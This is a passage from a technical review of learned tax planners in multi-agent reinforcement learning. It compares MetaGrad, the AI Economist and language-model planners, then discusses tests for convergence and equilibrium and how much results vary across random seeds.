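### Why MetaGrad failed in these tests

The causes differed between simulations. On Harvest, some MetaGrad runs did about as well as the language models, but others raised the lowest tax rate until agents stopped picking apples. On Clean Up, the planner's network initially gave a reward of about 1.5 for every kind of action, including doing nothing useful. At most learning rates, the agents' behaviour stopped changing before the planner had lowered that reward. Their updates then carried almost no information about the incentives, so the planner had no gradient to follow. Learning rates high enough to avoid this made training very unstable.

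In Contextual Escape Room, MetaGrad raised the rewards for both the active lever and the door to their maximum, and the door stayed shut. A carefully tuned penalty on incentives fixed this when the same lever was always active. When the active lever varied, all the incentives fell to zero before the planner learned to track which lever was active.

A one-update look-ahead may explain why this balance was so delicate. It scales an incentive's benefit by the agents' learning rate but counts its cost in full unless the designer scales that too. Gasztowtt and colleagues found that MetaGrad also failed on the original Escape Room without the incentive cost that Yang and colleagues had included. They say they may have missed the right settings, so the results show that MetaGrad is hard to tune, not that it cannot solve these problems.

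### How far the comparison is fair

MetaGrad's agents trained for only one convergence episode per planner update and were never reset to their starting weights, because unrolling more episodes would have taken too much memory and computation. The other planners received payoffs from agents that had adapted for longer, so the results can't separate the effect of meta-gradients from the effect of a short inner loop. Running the ε-greedy bandit with one convergence episode and no resets would help to separate them.

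Gasztowtt and colleagues found the same pattern when they plotted total steps for Harvest and Contextual Escape Room, so counting only the measured steps does not explain MetaGrad's failure. The pattern held in Contextual Escape Room although MetaGrad made 1,000 times as many planner updates there as the other methods.

The other comparisons do depend on which steps are counted. On Harvest, the language models' payoffs were averaged over three measured episodes per proposal, compared with one for the other planners, which puts convergence at about 12 proposals for GPT-4o mini and 984 for the AI Economist. Including the five episodes per proposal in which the agents converge, GPT-4o mini used about 96,000 steps and the AI Economist 5.9 million. The AI Economist therefore used 27 times as many measured steps as GPT-4o mini, but 61 times as many steps in total.

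The language models also started with more information. Their prompts described the game, and some included the fact that agents overharvest when there is no tax. When Gasztowtt and colleagues replaced this information with a request to maximise an unknown function, both models did significantly worse in all three simulations. Harvest and Clean Up are also well-known benchmarks, so the models' training data may have included text about them.

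The comparison is weak evidence about the stability of the AI Economist's own training recipe, in which the planner and agents learn at the same time. In the comparison, the agents adapted afresh to every proposed rule, so each rule's average payoff stayed fixed throughout training instead of shifting as the agents learned. This makes the planner's task a bandit problem, which is a good reason to reset the agents when the rule has only a few numbers.

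### Does the planner need to observe the economy?

Gasztowtt and colleagues also tested whether planners use what they observe. In Gather-Trade-Build, they replaced all of the AI Economist planner's observations with a constant, using 3 seeds. In Escape Room, they removed MetaGrad's planner network and learned the incentives directly, using 10 seeds. Performance did not change in either case. In their own three simulations, past observations such as the number of apples left did not measurably help either planner.

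They conclude that fixed rules are enough in these environments. But an ablation compares only the policies that training found, so the planners might have failed to learn a better rule that uses the observations. Fixed rules could plausibly be enough in Gather-Trade-Build, though, because every episode follows the same basic pattern. Any new planner there should at least beat the best fixed schedule.

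A richer economy does not necessarily need a flexible rule. If the worker in the tax example became twice as productive, revenue at any tax rate would quadruple, but the best tax would still be 50 per cent. The best tax does change if the worker's responsiveness changes. Suppose labour is (1 − t)^e, where e alternates between 1 and 3. The best taxes are then 50 and 25 per cent, and a planner that observes e collects 0.178 on average. The best fixed tax, about 39 per cent, collects 0.163, so observing e raises revenue by 9 per cent.

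The ablation would therefore be more informative in a simulation where agents respond differently to tax at different times in an episode, for example because they can move income abroad only in some periods. A fixed schedule also prevents the planner from threatening to change taxes in one period in response to what agents did in an earlier one.

### Newer language-model planners

In *LLM Economist*, the tax planner and its 100 workers all ran on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a small language model from 2024. At the start of each tax year, the planner could change each tax rate by up to 20 percentage points. Its prompt contained recent results, the best tax schedule so far, and instructions to explore at first and later keep what worked.

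The length of the tax year mattered a great deal:

| Steps per tax year | Share of the best possible welfare |
| --- | --- |
| 8 | 62.3% |
| 16 | 64.9% |
| 64 | 84.9% |
| 128 | 90.0% |
| 256 | 90.0% |

The workers' utility stopped changing about 120 steps after a new tax, which fits the lack of improvement beyond 128 steps. Runs with longer tax years were also longer overall, but the number of tax years stayed between about 23 and 47, so extra proposals don't explain the trend. Waiting for agents to adapt therefore helps a language-model planner too. Welfare also depended on the wording of the prompt. Removing the instruction to explore lowered welfare from 84.9 to 77.9 per cent of the best possible, and removing the instruction to keep good schedules lowered it to 63.0 per cent. The tables don't include the spread across runs for any of these figures.

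In the detailed results, the language model's tax schedule produced lower welfare than the schedule labelled Saez, although the abstract reports higher welfare than under Saez's tax formula. With seven brackets, the language model's schedule raised welfare 93 per cent above the US federal rates, while the Saez schedule, which came from a grid search, raised it by 114 per cent. The Saez schedules were also made by adjusting the language model's solution. The experiment therefore supports using a language model to find a good region quickly and a numerical search to refine the solution.

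A planner that learns from a list of past results has its own problem with non-stationarity. The drone-navigation system *CoNav-UAV* gives each written guideline in its leader's memory a score Q, which moves towards the reward R whenever the leader uses that guideline:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \eta\,(R - Q)$$

Here η is a learning rate. The score settles at the guideline's average reward only if conditions stay the same, but the follower improves after every round of training. A guideline that failed with an unskilled follower can therefore keep its low score even after the follower is skilled enough to carry it out. In the tests by Gasztowtt and colleagues, old results stayed valid because the agents' training started from the same point for every proposal. If agents keep learning throughout, the results in the planner's prompt would need labels like the fingerprints on stored experience.

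## What shows that a run has converged?

Most rules for deciding when a run has finished learning are based on whether a curve has stopped changing. Gasztowtt and colleagues used such a rule to compare how quickly different planners converged. A flat curve is weak evidence of an equilibrium, because learning can stall early and smoothing can hide continuing changes. Retraining the agents to see whether they can still gain gives stronger evidence. The planner needs a separate test, in which its rules change and the agents adapt.

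### Flat curves

Gasztowtt and colleagues smoothed each run's payoff and moved a window along it. A run counted as converged once the largest relative change within the window was below 5 per cent. The window lengths were:

| Planner | Harvest and Contextual Escape Room | Clean Up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language models | 10 | 20 |
| All others | 400 | 800 |

The window lengths are presumably measured in planner proposals, since a single Harvest episode lasts 1,000 time steps. Gasztowtt and colleagues lengthened the windows until the average convergence times matched the trends in the averaged curves. They acknowledge that this choice is ambiguous, so they also plot the convergence time of every run.

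A run that is still improving slowly can pass this rule. A language-model planner that improved its payoff by 4 per cent every 10 proposals would pass at once, but its payoff would rise by 42 per cent over the 90 proposals of a Harvest run. A run whose economy has collapsed would also pass, so Gasztowtt and colleagues count runs with trivial performance as not converged.

The planner's payoff can also stay nearly level while its tax rates keep changing. In the one-worker example, revenue after adaptation is 0.25 at a tax of 50 per cent and 0.24 at 40 or 60 per cent. A planner whose tax kept moving between 40 and 60 per cent would pass a 5 per cent rule applied to revenue. Applying the rule to the tax rates and the agents' labour as well is safer.

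A small or shrinking learning rate can make a learning curve flatten far from equilibrium. Suppose the planner follows the correct gradient, 1 − 2t, from a tax of zero, with a learning rate that starts at 0.002 and falls by 1 per cent at every update. The learning rates add up to only 0.2, so the tax never rises above about 16.5 per cent, however long the run lasts. Revenue there is 0.138, little more than half the maximum.

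Loss of exploration has a similar effect. If an agent chooses between two actions and picks the better one with probability p, the gradient for the log-odds of the better action is p(1 − p) times the difference in return. When working returns 10 more than standing still, the gradient is 2.5 at p = 0.5 but only 0.01 at p = 0.001. At the lower probability, the agent would try working an average of 0.6 times in a batch of 600 decisions, so most batches would give it little or nothing to learn from.

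Averaging can also hide cycles. For example, a moving average over 200 episodes removes a regular cycle that repeats every 50 episodes. A smooth cycle much longer than the plot can look flat too, if the plot covers only the part near its highest or lowest point, where it changes slowly.

Published simulations draw different conclusions from a plateau in rewards, which can show at most that training has reached a stationary solution. *Margin Play* (2026), a simulation of Brazilian oil policy with six learning agents, reports "stable convergence" because average returns levelled off after about 2,000 episodes. *Game Theory and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Zonal Ancillary Markets* (2025) also found that the rewards of competing electricity producers levelled off, but it describes the result as a stationary solution that may not be an equilibrium.

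### Exploitability

A direct test asks how much each learner could gain by changing only its own policy. *Simultaneous AlphaZero* (2025) gives the usual measure, called the Nash gap or NashConv:

$$\text{NashConv}(\pi) = \sum_i \Big[\max_{\pi_i'} U_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})\Big]$$

Each term is the difference between learner i's best possible return against the others' current policies and the return it gets now. No term can be negative, and the sum is zero only at a Nash equilibrium.

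This generalises exploitability, a measure from two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. Exploitability measures how far a policy's result against its worst-case opponent falls below the value of the game, which is the same at every equilibrium. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses symmetric video games, where that value is zero. A tax economy has no such single value, because its equilibria can give the same learner different payoffs, so the comparison has to start from each learner's current return.

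An algorithm can have a higher return than another and also be more exploitable. Rawat compared two algorithms in a game with a very large population, using 10 seeds each. One had an average return of −1,021 and an exploitability of 87, while the other had a lower average return of −1,187 and a lower exploitability of 60. Rawat warns against using the returns to rank the two by welfare, because each algorithm led the population along a different path.

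Adding up the gains can mislead when learners have different reward scales, as firms and consumers do in the economy of Curry and colleagues. An unscaled sum there would mostly reflect the firms' gains, so reporting each group's gains separately is more informative.

The maximum in the formula is hard to compute. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) explain in *Approximate Exploitability* that an exact best response requires searching the whole game tree, which is impossible in large games. They instead used search and reinforcement learning to train an approximate best response. Its result approached the exact value in small games, and in large games it learned to exploit even an AlphaZero agent.

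More recent work on general-sum games often assumes that the search can be solved instead of carrying it out. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) bounds the sum of gains for policies learned from stored data, with any number of players. The proof assumes a solver that finds the exact equilibrium of the game estimated from that data, a condition that neural-network training in a large economy does not meet.

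*DICE* (2026), which trains groups of language-model agents, uses a cheaper estimate as a stopping rule. It averages the gap between the best action and the chosen one, according to the learned value function, over the situations in stored experience:

$$\text{ABR} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{h \in \mathcal{B}} \Big[\max_a \hat{Q}_i(h, a) - \hat{Q}_i(h, a_i)\Big]$$

Training stops when this average falls below 0.1. The average bounds the true gap, up to constants, only if the value function's error is below 0.001 and the stored experience covers at least 80 per cent of the reachable situations.

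An idle agent in the AI Economist would fail the coverage condition. Because it never gathers materials, it never reaches a state where it holds wood and stone but doesn't build. A good value function would show a large gap in that state, but the average doesn't include it.

### Retraining one group at a time

Curry and colleagues tested their economies by freezing two of the three groups (consumers, firms and the government) and training the third for many more iterations. Curry and colleagues report the following gains at the end of training, over 10 random seeds, as fractions of the reward improvement during training:

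| Group retrained | Upper limit across runs | Upper limit apart from a few anomalies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consumers | 3% | 0.2% |
| Firms | 10% | 5% |
| Government | 1% | 0.1% |

The test is at least strong enough to find gains in poor policies, as its much larger gains in the middle of training show.

The percentages depend on how low each group's reward was at the start. Suppose a consumer's reward rises from −200 to 10 during training. A further gain of 6.3 would be 3 per cent of that improvement but 63 per cent of the final reward. Reporting gains in the original units as well would avoid this problem.

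Even when every agent is close to its best return, welfare and the planner's reward can still change noticeably as the agents finish adapting. At a tax of 50 per cent, a worker that supplies 0.6 units when 0.5 would be best gets a utility of 0.12 instead of 0.125. Retraining would raise its utility by about 4 per cent, but revenue would fall from 0.30 to 0.25, so the planner's reward was 20 per cent too high before retraining.

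### Why measured gains are only a lower bound

Retraining may not find the best policy, so the true possible gain is at least as large as the gain it finds, apart from sampling error. Curry and colleagues correctly call their values lower bounds, although Rawat describes them as upper bounds. The gains found in their test were "less than 3 per cent", but a consumer might be able to gain more than that.

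The test is weakest when retraining starts from the policy under examination. An agent that has learned to stand still would keep standing still, and the measured gain would be zero. A newly initialised agent can avoid this problem, though labour costs may need to be introduced gradually, as they were for the original agents.

*Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (2026), which simulates how opinions spread, froze the trained population, chose three agents at random and retrained each from new weights in a separate test. In some settings these agents gained up to 20 per cent, which shows that the population's policies had become stable without reaching a Nash equilibrium. Testing every agent would have been more thorough, but it would have taken too much computation for a large population.

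Using several learning methods tightens the lower bound. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains three responses for one agent against a frozen population, two with different policy-gradient methods and one that looks a single step ahead. Each is trained for 50,000 simulated episodes. The paper then measures each response's return over 1,000 further episodes and takes the one with the largest return as the estimated best response.

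Averaging returns over 1,000 episodes still leaves some noise. If returns vary from episode to episode with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of their mean, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.45 per cent. A measured gain of 0.5 per cent could then easily be due to chance. Picking the largest of three noisy estimates also exaggerates the gain, so the winning response needs a second evaluation on new episodes.

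*NashPG* (2025) trains a fresh opponent against the frozen policy at every checkpoint, which shows whether exploitability is still falling. For two small poker games, it also calculates exploitability exactly. A tax simulator could similarly retrain agents against the frozen policies at each checkpoint. A very small version of the economy, where the true gain can be calculated exactly, would then show how much of that gain the retrained agents find.

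Upper bounds on possible gains exist for some auctions. *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions* (2024) estimates the bidders' current utilities from N samples. With n bidders and probability at least 1 − δ, the error for every bidder is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\log\frac{2n}{\delta}}$$

For four bidders, 100,000 samples and δ = 0.05, this is 0.01. Bounding the utility of the best response is harder, and the proof does so by adding up four approximation errors. *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests* (2023) obtains an upper bound for auctions with several stages by dividing signals and actions into a fine grid. The bound requires continuous utilities and covers only strategies that change gradually with a bidder's information. An agent in Gather-Trade-Build chooses among 50 actions at each of 1,000 steps, so a grid over its possible plans would be far too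 large.

### Whole groups and single agents

Curry and colleagues retrained all 100 consumers together because the consumers share one network. They call the result an approximate equilibrium of a "meta-game" whose players are the three groups. Individual consumers may still have reasons to change their behaviour in such an equilibrium.

Suppose 100 identical workers pay a 50 per cent tax and share the revenue equally. If worker i supplies l_i units and the average is l̄, its utility is

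$$U_i = 0.5\,l_i + 0.5\,\bar{l} - \tfrac{1}{2}l_i^2$$

A worker that earns one more coin keeps 0.505 of it, including its one-hundredth share of the tax. Its own best response is therefore to supply 0.505 units. As a group, the workers get all their tax back, so they would do best if everyone supplied 1 unit.

If every worker supplies 1 unit, each gets 0.5. The workers cannot improve on this by changing together, so they pass a test for the best group policy. But if one worker alone cuts back to 0.505 units, it gets 0.62, which is 24 per cent more.

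Retraining the group can produce a negative gain. With a shared network that learns from each worker's own reward, all the workers would cut back to 0.505 units, and everyone's utility would fall to 0.38. Curry and colleagues saw consumers' average utility fall in some tests, which they attribute to competition for limited goods. Such a fall is not evidence of equilibrium, because each consumer may have been able to gain by changing its behaviour while the others kept theirs fixed.

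The remedy is to give one agent its own copy of the network and retrain it while the others stay frozen. In a varied economy, the tested agents should cover different skills and roles, since a random sample could miss the only builder. The AI Economist's smaller economy has only four agents, so testing all of them would be practical.

### Why the planner needs a different test

A Nash test holds the agents' policies fixed while the planner looks for a better policy. It therefore accounts for how the agents' current policies respond to new rules, but not for how further training under those rules would change the agents' policies.

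The earlier worker that adapted only half as much as it should shows the problem. The tax settled at 67 per cent, where the worker supplied the right amount of labour for that rate. Retraining the worker at this tax brings no gain, and neither does retraining the planner against the frozen worker. Both pass, but revenue is 11 per cent below the maximum:

| Tax rate | Revenue with the worker frozen | Revenue after the worker retrains |
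| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.208 | 0.250 |
| 60% | 0.220 | 0.240 |
| 67% | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 75% | 0.219 | 0.188 |

The frozen test can also reject the right policy. If the worker's supply is held at 0.5 units, a planner at the optimal tax of 50 per cent seems able to double its revenue by taxing everything, but that gain disappears once the worker adapts. NashConv has the same fault in the small payoff table used to introduce Stackelberg equilibrium. When the planner commits to bottom and the agent plays right, NashConv is 1, because the planner could earn 4 instead of 3 if the agent didn't react. At top-left NashConv is zero, although the planner earns only 2.

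*A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* separates the two questions by defining a regret for each side. If b(π_p) is the agents' best response to the planner's policy π_p, the regrets are

$$R_{\text{agent}} = \max_{\pi'} U(\pi_p, \pi') - U(\pi_p, \pi)$$

$$R_{\text{planner}} = \max_{\pi_p'} W\big(\pi_p', b(\pi_p')\big) - W\big(\pi_p, b(\pi_p)\big)$$

In the second formula, the agents respond again to every alternative policy. This meets the condition in *Oracles & Followers* that a planner's score must come from agents that have adapted to its rules. The framework's experiments do not estimate either regret, so its learned controller is presented as a promising operating point, not a certified equilibrium.

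With several agents, b(π_p) is an equilibrium that training has to find. Curry and colleagues note that no known algorithm is guaranteed to find it when the agents differ from one another. The planner's test is therefore also approximate, and its result depends on how well the agents retrain.

Rawat reports that exploitability fell steadily in the government-and-households system by Mi and colleagues, and takes this as a sign of convergence to an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium. That conclusion requires the households to adapt to each alternative tax policy. If their policies were held fixed while the government changed its taxes, the measure would test for a Nash equilibrium instead.

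### A protocol for testing a planner

A practical test for a system like the AI Economist could proceed as follows:

1. **Save the final policies.** Check that tax rates, labour and trade have levelled off in each run, as well as reward.
2. **Test individual agents.** With everyone else frozen, retrain one agent at each skill level, once from its current weights and several times from new ones. Repeat the test on a checkpoint from the middle of training to see whether it can detect gains.
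3. **Choose alternative rules.** Include small changes to each tax bracket, the best fixed schedule and policies from other runs. Distant alternatives matter because small changes may have no effect even when a better policy exists.
4. **Retrain all the agents under each rule.** Hold the rule fixed and start one set of agents from their current weights and another from scratch. Include the original rule, so that any benefit of extra training does not count as a benefit of a new rule.
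5. **Test the retrained agents.** Repeat step 2 for the most promising rules to check that the agents have finished adapting.
6. **Compare welfare on new episodes.** Then repeat the comparison between the original rule and the best alternative with new random seeds.

Fresh agents matter in step 4 because the existing ones may have kept habits from earlier taxes, like the agent in the restaurant game that kept going to its own favourite. If fresh and existing agents reach different welfare under the same rule, that rule probably has more than one stable outcome, and both results belong in the test report.

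To decide how long agents should retrain, Gasztowtt and colleagues looked for the smallest number of episodes after which the agents behaved as expected under known conditions. They did this before their main experiments. For example, agents in Harvest had to overharvest when there was no tax, and agents in Contextual Escape Room had to open the door under the best incentives. These checks set only a minimum, because an agent can overharvest without having found its best response.

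If incomplete retraining can change the measured welfare of any rule by up to δ, a comparison between two rules can be wrong by up to 2δ. Training for much longer under two or three of the rules gives an estimate of δ. An alternative that beats the original rule by less than 2δ does not show that the planner has failed.

Chance also creates false gains. Raising or lowering each of the AI Economist's seven rates gives 14 alternatives. If all 14 were as good as the original, the best-looking one would still appear better than average by about 1.7 standard errors. This is why step 6 includes a repeat.

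The whole protocol takes a lot of computation. With 100 million steps and three seeds for each of those 14 alternatives and the original rule, step 4 would take 4.5 billion steps for one set of agents. The AI Economist's original training took about 1 billion. A smaller test with three or four well-chosen alternatives would still be more informative about the planner than a longer training curve. If one of them clearly beats the original rule, the planner has not found its best policy, but if none does, an untested rule may still be better.

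### Economies with a known answer

The most conclusive test of convergence is to run the algorithm on a problem whose solution is already known. Zheng and colleagues did this in 2021 with a one-step economy, in which the planner sets taxes once and each of 100 agents then chooses how many hours to work. An agent with hourly wage ν earns νl for l hours of work. The tax revenue is shared equally among the agents, and an agent's utility is its income after tax and redistribution minus 0.0005 l^3.5.

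If an agent ignores the hundredth of its own tax that it gets back, its best response to a marginal tax rate τ is

$$l^* = \left(\frac{(1-\tau)\,\nu}{0.00175}\right)^{0.4}$$

Without tax, the least skilled agent, with a wage of 1.24, would work about 14 hours, and the most skilled, with a wage of 159.1, about 96 hours. A 50 per cent tax would cut each agent's hours by 24 per cent. Hours respond to tax in the same proportion at every wage, whatever the other agents do. These are the conditions under which Saez's formula gives the best tax rates.

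Across five random seeds, the AI Economist's taxes closely matched those from Saez's formula. Welfare under the two did not differ by a statistically significant amount, and it was substantially lower with no taxes or with the US federal rates. With only five seeds, a small shortfall could have gone undetected. The match between the tax schedules is stronger evidence of convergence than the similar welfare, because welfare changes little near the optimum and somewhat different taxes could have produced a similar result.

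This result shows that the planner and agents can learn a known optimum together, which makes a basic error in the algorithm or the code less likely. It also tests the planner's part of the problem, since the formula accounts for how agents respond to taxes. But the agents' task is easy because they make one decision, cannot affect one another's best choice, and don't need to discover a long sequence of actions before they earn anything.

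Gather-Trade-Build has none of these simplifications, so success in the one-step economy does not show that training in the larger one avoids collapse, cycles or a poor equilibrium.

Saez's formula also no longer gives a known answer to check a run against in Gather-Trade-Build. In the four-agent economy, a standard regression estimated the elasticity of income with respect to tax at about 0.87, but welfare was highest when the formula assumed an elasticity of about 3. Zheng and colleagues attribute much of this mismatch to interactions between agents, which the formula leaves out.

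The AI Economist's taxes beat the best version of the formula there, a strong baseline, by 8 per cent on the weighted sum of utilities and by 12 per cent on equality multiplied by productivity. Nobody has calculated the optimal taxes for that economy, so these gains don't show how close the learned taxes are to the optimum.

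## Why do runs with different random seeds disagree, and what narrows the spread?

Two runs with different random seeds can both pass the tests for convergence and still end with different taxes and welfare. The seed determines a run's initial network weights, the actions the learners sample and the chance events in the simulation, such as where new stone appears. It can therefore affect which agent builds a house first or which taxes the planner tries. Later training may correct these differences, so that every run ends near the same result, or amplify them, so that runs settle on different results.

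### Noise and separate outcomes

Let Y be the welfare at the end of a run and K the outcome the run reaches, such as a busy economy or an idle one. The law of total variance splits the variance across runs into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(Y \mid K)\big] + \text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid K]\big)$$

The first term in the sum is the variance from noise around each outcome, and the second is the variance from the gaps between outcomes. Suppose half the runs end near 40 and half near 10, with a standard deviation of 2 within each group. Noise contributes 2² = 4 to the variance and the gap contributes 15² = 225, so the total standard deviation is √229, or about 15.1. Removing all the noise would reduce it only to 15, while getting every run to the same outcome would reduce it to 2.

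The average of such runs is 25, although no run ends near 25. The average also varies from one set of seeds to another. With ten seeds, there is about a one-in-three chance of a split at least as uneven as seven to three, which makes the average roughly 31 or more, or 19 or less. Two research groups running identical code could therefore report averages of 31 and 19.

Runs with different seeds can disagree even when there is only one learner. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten runs of one algorithm on a simulated running robot, with identical settings apart from the random seed. When the runs were split into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves differed enough for a t-test to give p = 0.0016. That p-value probably overstates the evidence, because neighbouring points on a learning curve are not independent, but the gap was large enough to mislead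 anyone who saw only one group.

Runs can also disagree because some have not yet converged. In *Territory Paint Wars* (2026), which studies two competing PPO learners, win rates against a random opponent ranged from 55.7 to 93.9 per cent across ten seeds after 12,000 episodes. The two weakest runs were still improving, so the paper attributes the range to slow convergence rather than worse final policies, though only longer runs could confirm this.

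### Several end states in one economy

In Curry and colleagues' simulated economies, most runs without an export market ended in the poor outcome described earlier, but runs with exports varied widely in prices, wages, hours worked and consumption. Some firms kept prices high and sold abroad, while others cut prices and sold to consumers as well.

Across the solutions in which the government learned its taxes, welfare in the export economy ranged from about 3,000 to 4,000, compared with 3,160 under the best fixed tax. Learned taxes therefore did between about 5 per cent worse and 27 per cent better. Curry and colleagues report an improvement of almost 15 per cent for the best solution, which does not match the top of their range. Both the 15 and 27 per cent figures describe the best solution, so neither is a good estimate of what a new run would achieve.

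Some of this variety may come from the settings rather than the seeds, because they also varied the minimum export price, the export quota and the definition of welfare. They show training curves for only one setting, and all three seeds ended up with similar results there. Measuring how much the seed matters would take many runs of a single setting with different seeds.

Different end states also make it hard to tell how taxes affect welfare. Across the export solutions, tax rates accounted for only 6 per cent of the variation in welfare (r² = 0.06). When a run has high taxes and high welfare, the high welfare may be due to the prices and wages that its firms happened to settle on.

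*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) used a larger set of 22 seeds in TaxAI, a simulator in which a government and 100 households learn at the same time. It trained the government on the same seeds with and without the option of a universal basic income. With a given seed, the two versions usually reached similar GDP, and the median difference was typically below 15 per cent of the variation between seeds.

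Sharma suggests that each seed leads training into one of a few fiscal regimes, and that adding a basic income only adjusts policy within that regime. This is plausible but not established, because a seed also fixes the economy's chance events. Runs that share a seed could be similar because they had the same luck, even if outcomes vary smoothly across seeds. A plot of all 22 outcomes would show whether they form clusters.

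In small games, researchers can map how the starting point determines the outcome. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, studied Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. They started training from 441 evenly spaced pairs of policies. Ordinary policy gradients reached cooperation from 27 per cent of these pairs, and a boundary separated them from the pairs that led to defection. When the random seed sets the initial policies, it therefore largely determines which equilibrium training reaches.

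A correction was then added to each player's gradient to account for how its policy affects the other player's next updates, much as a meta-gradient does for a planner. The share of starting points that led to cooperation rose to 42.6 per cent. The correction made 72 more starting points lead to cooperation, and every starting point that already did so still did.

This changes which outcome runs reach but does not reduce noise, and it can widen the spread. If a share p of runs reaches the better of two outcomes, the variance between outcomes is p(1 − p) times the squared gap, which is largest at p = ½. Raising p from 27 to 42.6 per cent improves the average but also increases the standard deviation by about 11 per cent. The spread shrinks only as p moves well past one half.

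### Standard deviations, standard errors and single runs

The standard deviation describes how much runs differ, while the standard error describes how precisely the experiment has measured their average. Running more seeds shrinks the standard error but leaves the standard deviation roughly unchanged. A reader who wants to predict a new run needs the standard deviation.

The comparison by Gasztowtt and colleagues shows why the difference matters. On Harvest, the AI Economist's planner had an average payoff of 44.7 ± 0.7 and the ε-greedy bandit 44.0 ± 0.4. These are standard errors over 10 seeds, so multiplying by √10 gives standard deviations of about 2.2 and 1.3. The difference between the planners is 0.7, with a standard error of

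$$\sqrt{0.7^2 + 0.4^2} \approx 0.81$$

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference on Harvest runs from about −1.0 to 2.4, so we cannot tell from these data which planner is better there. On Clean Up, the AI Economist's payoff was clearly higher, at 43.9 ± 1.0 against 38.2 ± 1.1, a difference of 5.7 with a standard error of 1.5.

Planners with similar averages can also differ in reliability. Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged 44.4 ± 2.4 on Harvest, which implies a standard deviation of 7.6. The bandit planner's average was slightly lower, but its results varied less, so someone who could do only one run would have good reason to prefer it.

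Even an average with a standard deviation can hide how individual runs behaved, so it helps to plot every run. MetaGrad's payoff on Harvest averaged 16.5 over ten runs, with a standard error of 2.1. Gasztowtt and colleagues write that some of its runs reached payoffs similar to the other planners', which were mostly around 45. But given that average and standard error, none of the ten runs can have finished above about 36. Either the successful runs fell back before the end, or the description refers to other runs.

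A single run can also produce an entire result. Shcherbinin and colleagues tested their correction with neural networks in the cooking game Overcooked, where one version had the highest average return, 4.77 over 25 seeds, compared with 3.10 for ordinary PPO. But one of that version's seeds scored 117, and without it the average would have been about 0.1. The median was zero for every method. They therefore do not claim an improvement in Overcooked.

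The interquartile mean reduces the effect of such outliers by dropping the top and bottom quarters of the runs and averaging the rest. Rawat describes it as a replacement for the mean and the median when comparing algorithms. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022) combines it with confidence intervals from a stratified bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the runs within each task and recalculates the interquartile mean.

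When a planner and agents are trained together, the interquartile mean can leave out the runs that matter, because it drops the highest and lowest quarters of the results. If six of eight runs end at 40 and two collapse to 10, the mean is 32.5, but the interquartile mean is 40. That describes the typical run well but hides the fact that a quarter of runs failed. A report can avoid this by giving the share of runs that reached each outcome and the average within each.

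### Seed counts in planner-agent experiments

| Experiment | Seeds | Spread reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zheng and colleagues (2021), open map with 4 or 10 agents | 10 | Standard error and significance tests |
| Zheng and colleagues (2021), one-step economy and divided maps | 5 | Standard error and significance tests |
| Curry and colleagues, main experiments | 3 | Averaged training curves, separate points for final outcomes |
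| Curry and colleagues, retraining tests | 10 | Upper limits across runs |
| Gasztowtt and colleagues, main comparison | 10 | Standard error |
| Sharma | 22, shared by both policies | 95 per cent confidence interval |

The AI Economist's welfare gains over the Saez taxes in Gather-Trade-Build were statistically significant, so seed noise is unlikely to explain them. But the bar charts show only averages and standard errors, so we can't tell from them whether the ten runs formed clusters.

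Some other error bars in the same paper, such as those on the tax rates, are standard deviations across episodes. They show how much taxes vary when the simulation runs again with the trained networks, not how much they would vary after retraining. Zheng and colleagues used the last 400 episodes for each tax system. If ten runs contributed equally, each supplied 40 episodes with nearly the same policies, so the 400 episodes are far from 400 independent results.

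Choosing settings by their results on a few seeds also introduces a bias, because the chosen settings tend to look better than they are. For the AI Economist's planner on Harvest, Gasztowtt and colleagues searched 32 combinations of settings with three seeds each. If all 32 were equally good and runs had a standard deviation of 2.2 apples, the top-scoring combination would still typically beat the average by about 2.6 apples. Final runs on new seeds remove this bias, while reusing the tuning seeds would keep part of it.

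### How many seeds are enough?

When results cluster around one outcome, the half-width of a 95 per cent confidence interval for the average depends on the number of seeds as follows:

| Seeds | Half-width, in standard deviations |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 0.5 |

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured the same pattern on a benchmark for safe robot control with a single learner. Their intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that, and they chose to use ten seeds.

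Comparing two methods takes more. To detect a true difference Δ between methods whose runs have standard deviation σ, with a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of success, each method needs about

$$n \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

seeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026), on reinforcement learning for language models, gives about 100 seeds for a gain of 2 percentage points and 16 for a gain of 5. Those numbers correspond to a σ of about 5 points. Applied to the two Harvest planners, with their different standard deviations, the same reasoning gives about 100 seeds each to detect a true difference of 0.7.

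The σ in this formula must come from independent runs. *What Broke & Why* points out that variation between checkpoints of one run doesn't measure how much results differ between seeds. A planner whose welfare barely changes between checkpoints may still end at a different level of welfare with another seed.

Without an uncertainty estimate, small samples are close to useless for comparisons. Rawat reports that when Agarwal and colleagues analysed Atari games in 2021 with five runs per task, comparing averages alone made random noise look beneficial about half the time. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking, concludes that reliably identifying the best algorithm can take hundreds or thousands of seeds per task. That many runs is impractical for most economic simulations, so researchers with ten seeds should draw conclusions only about large differences.

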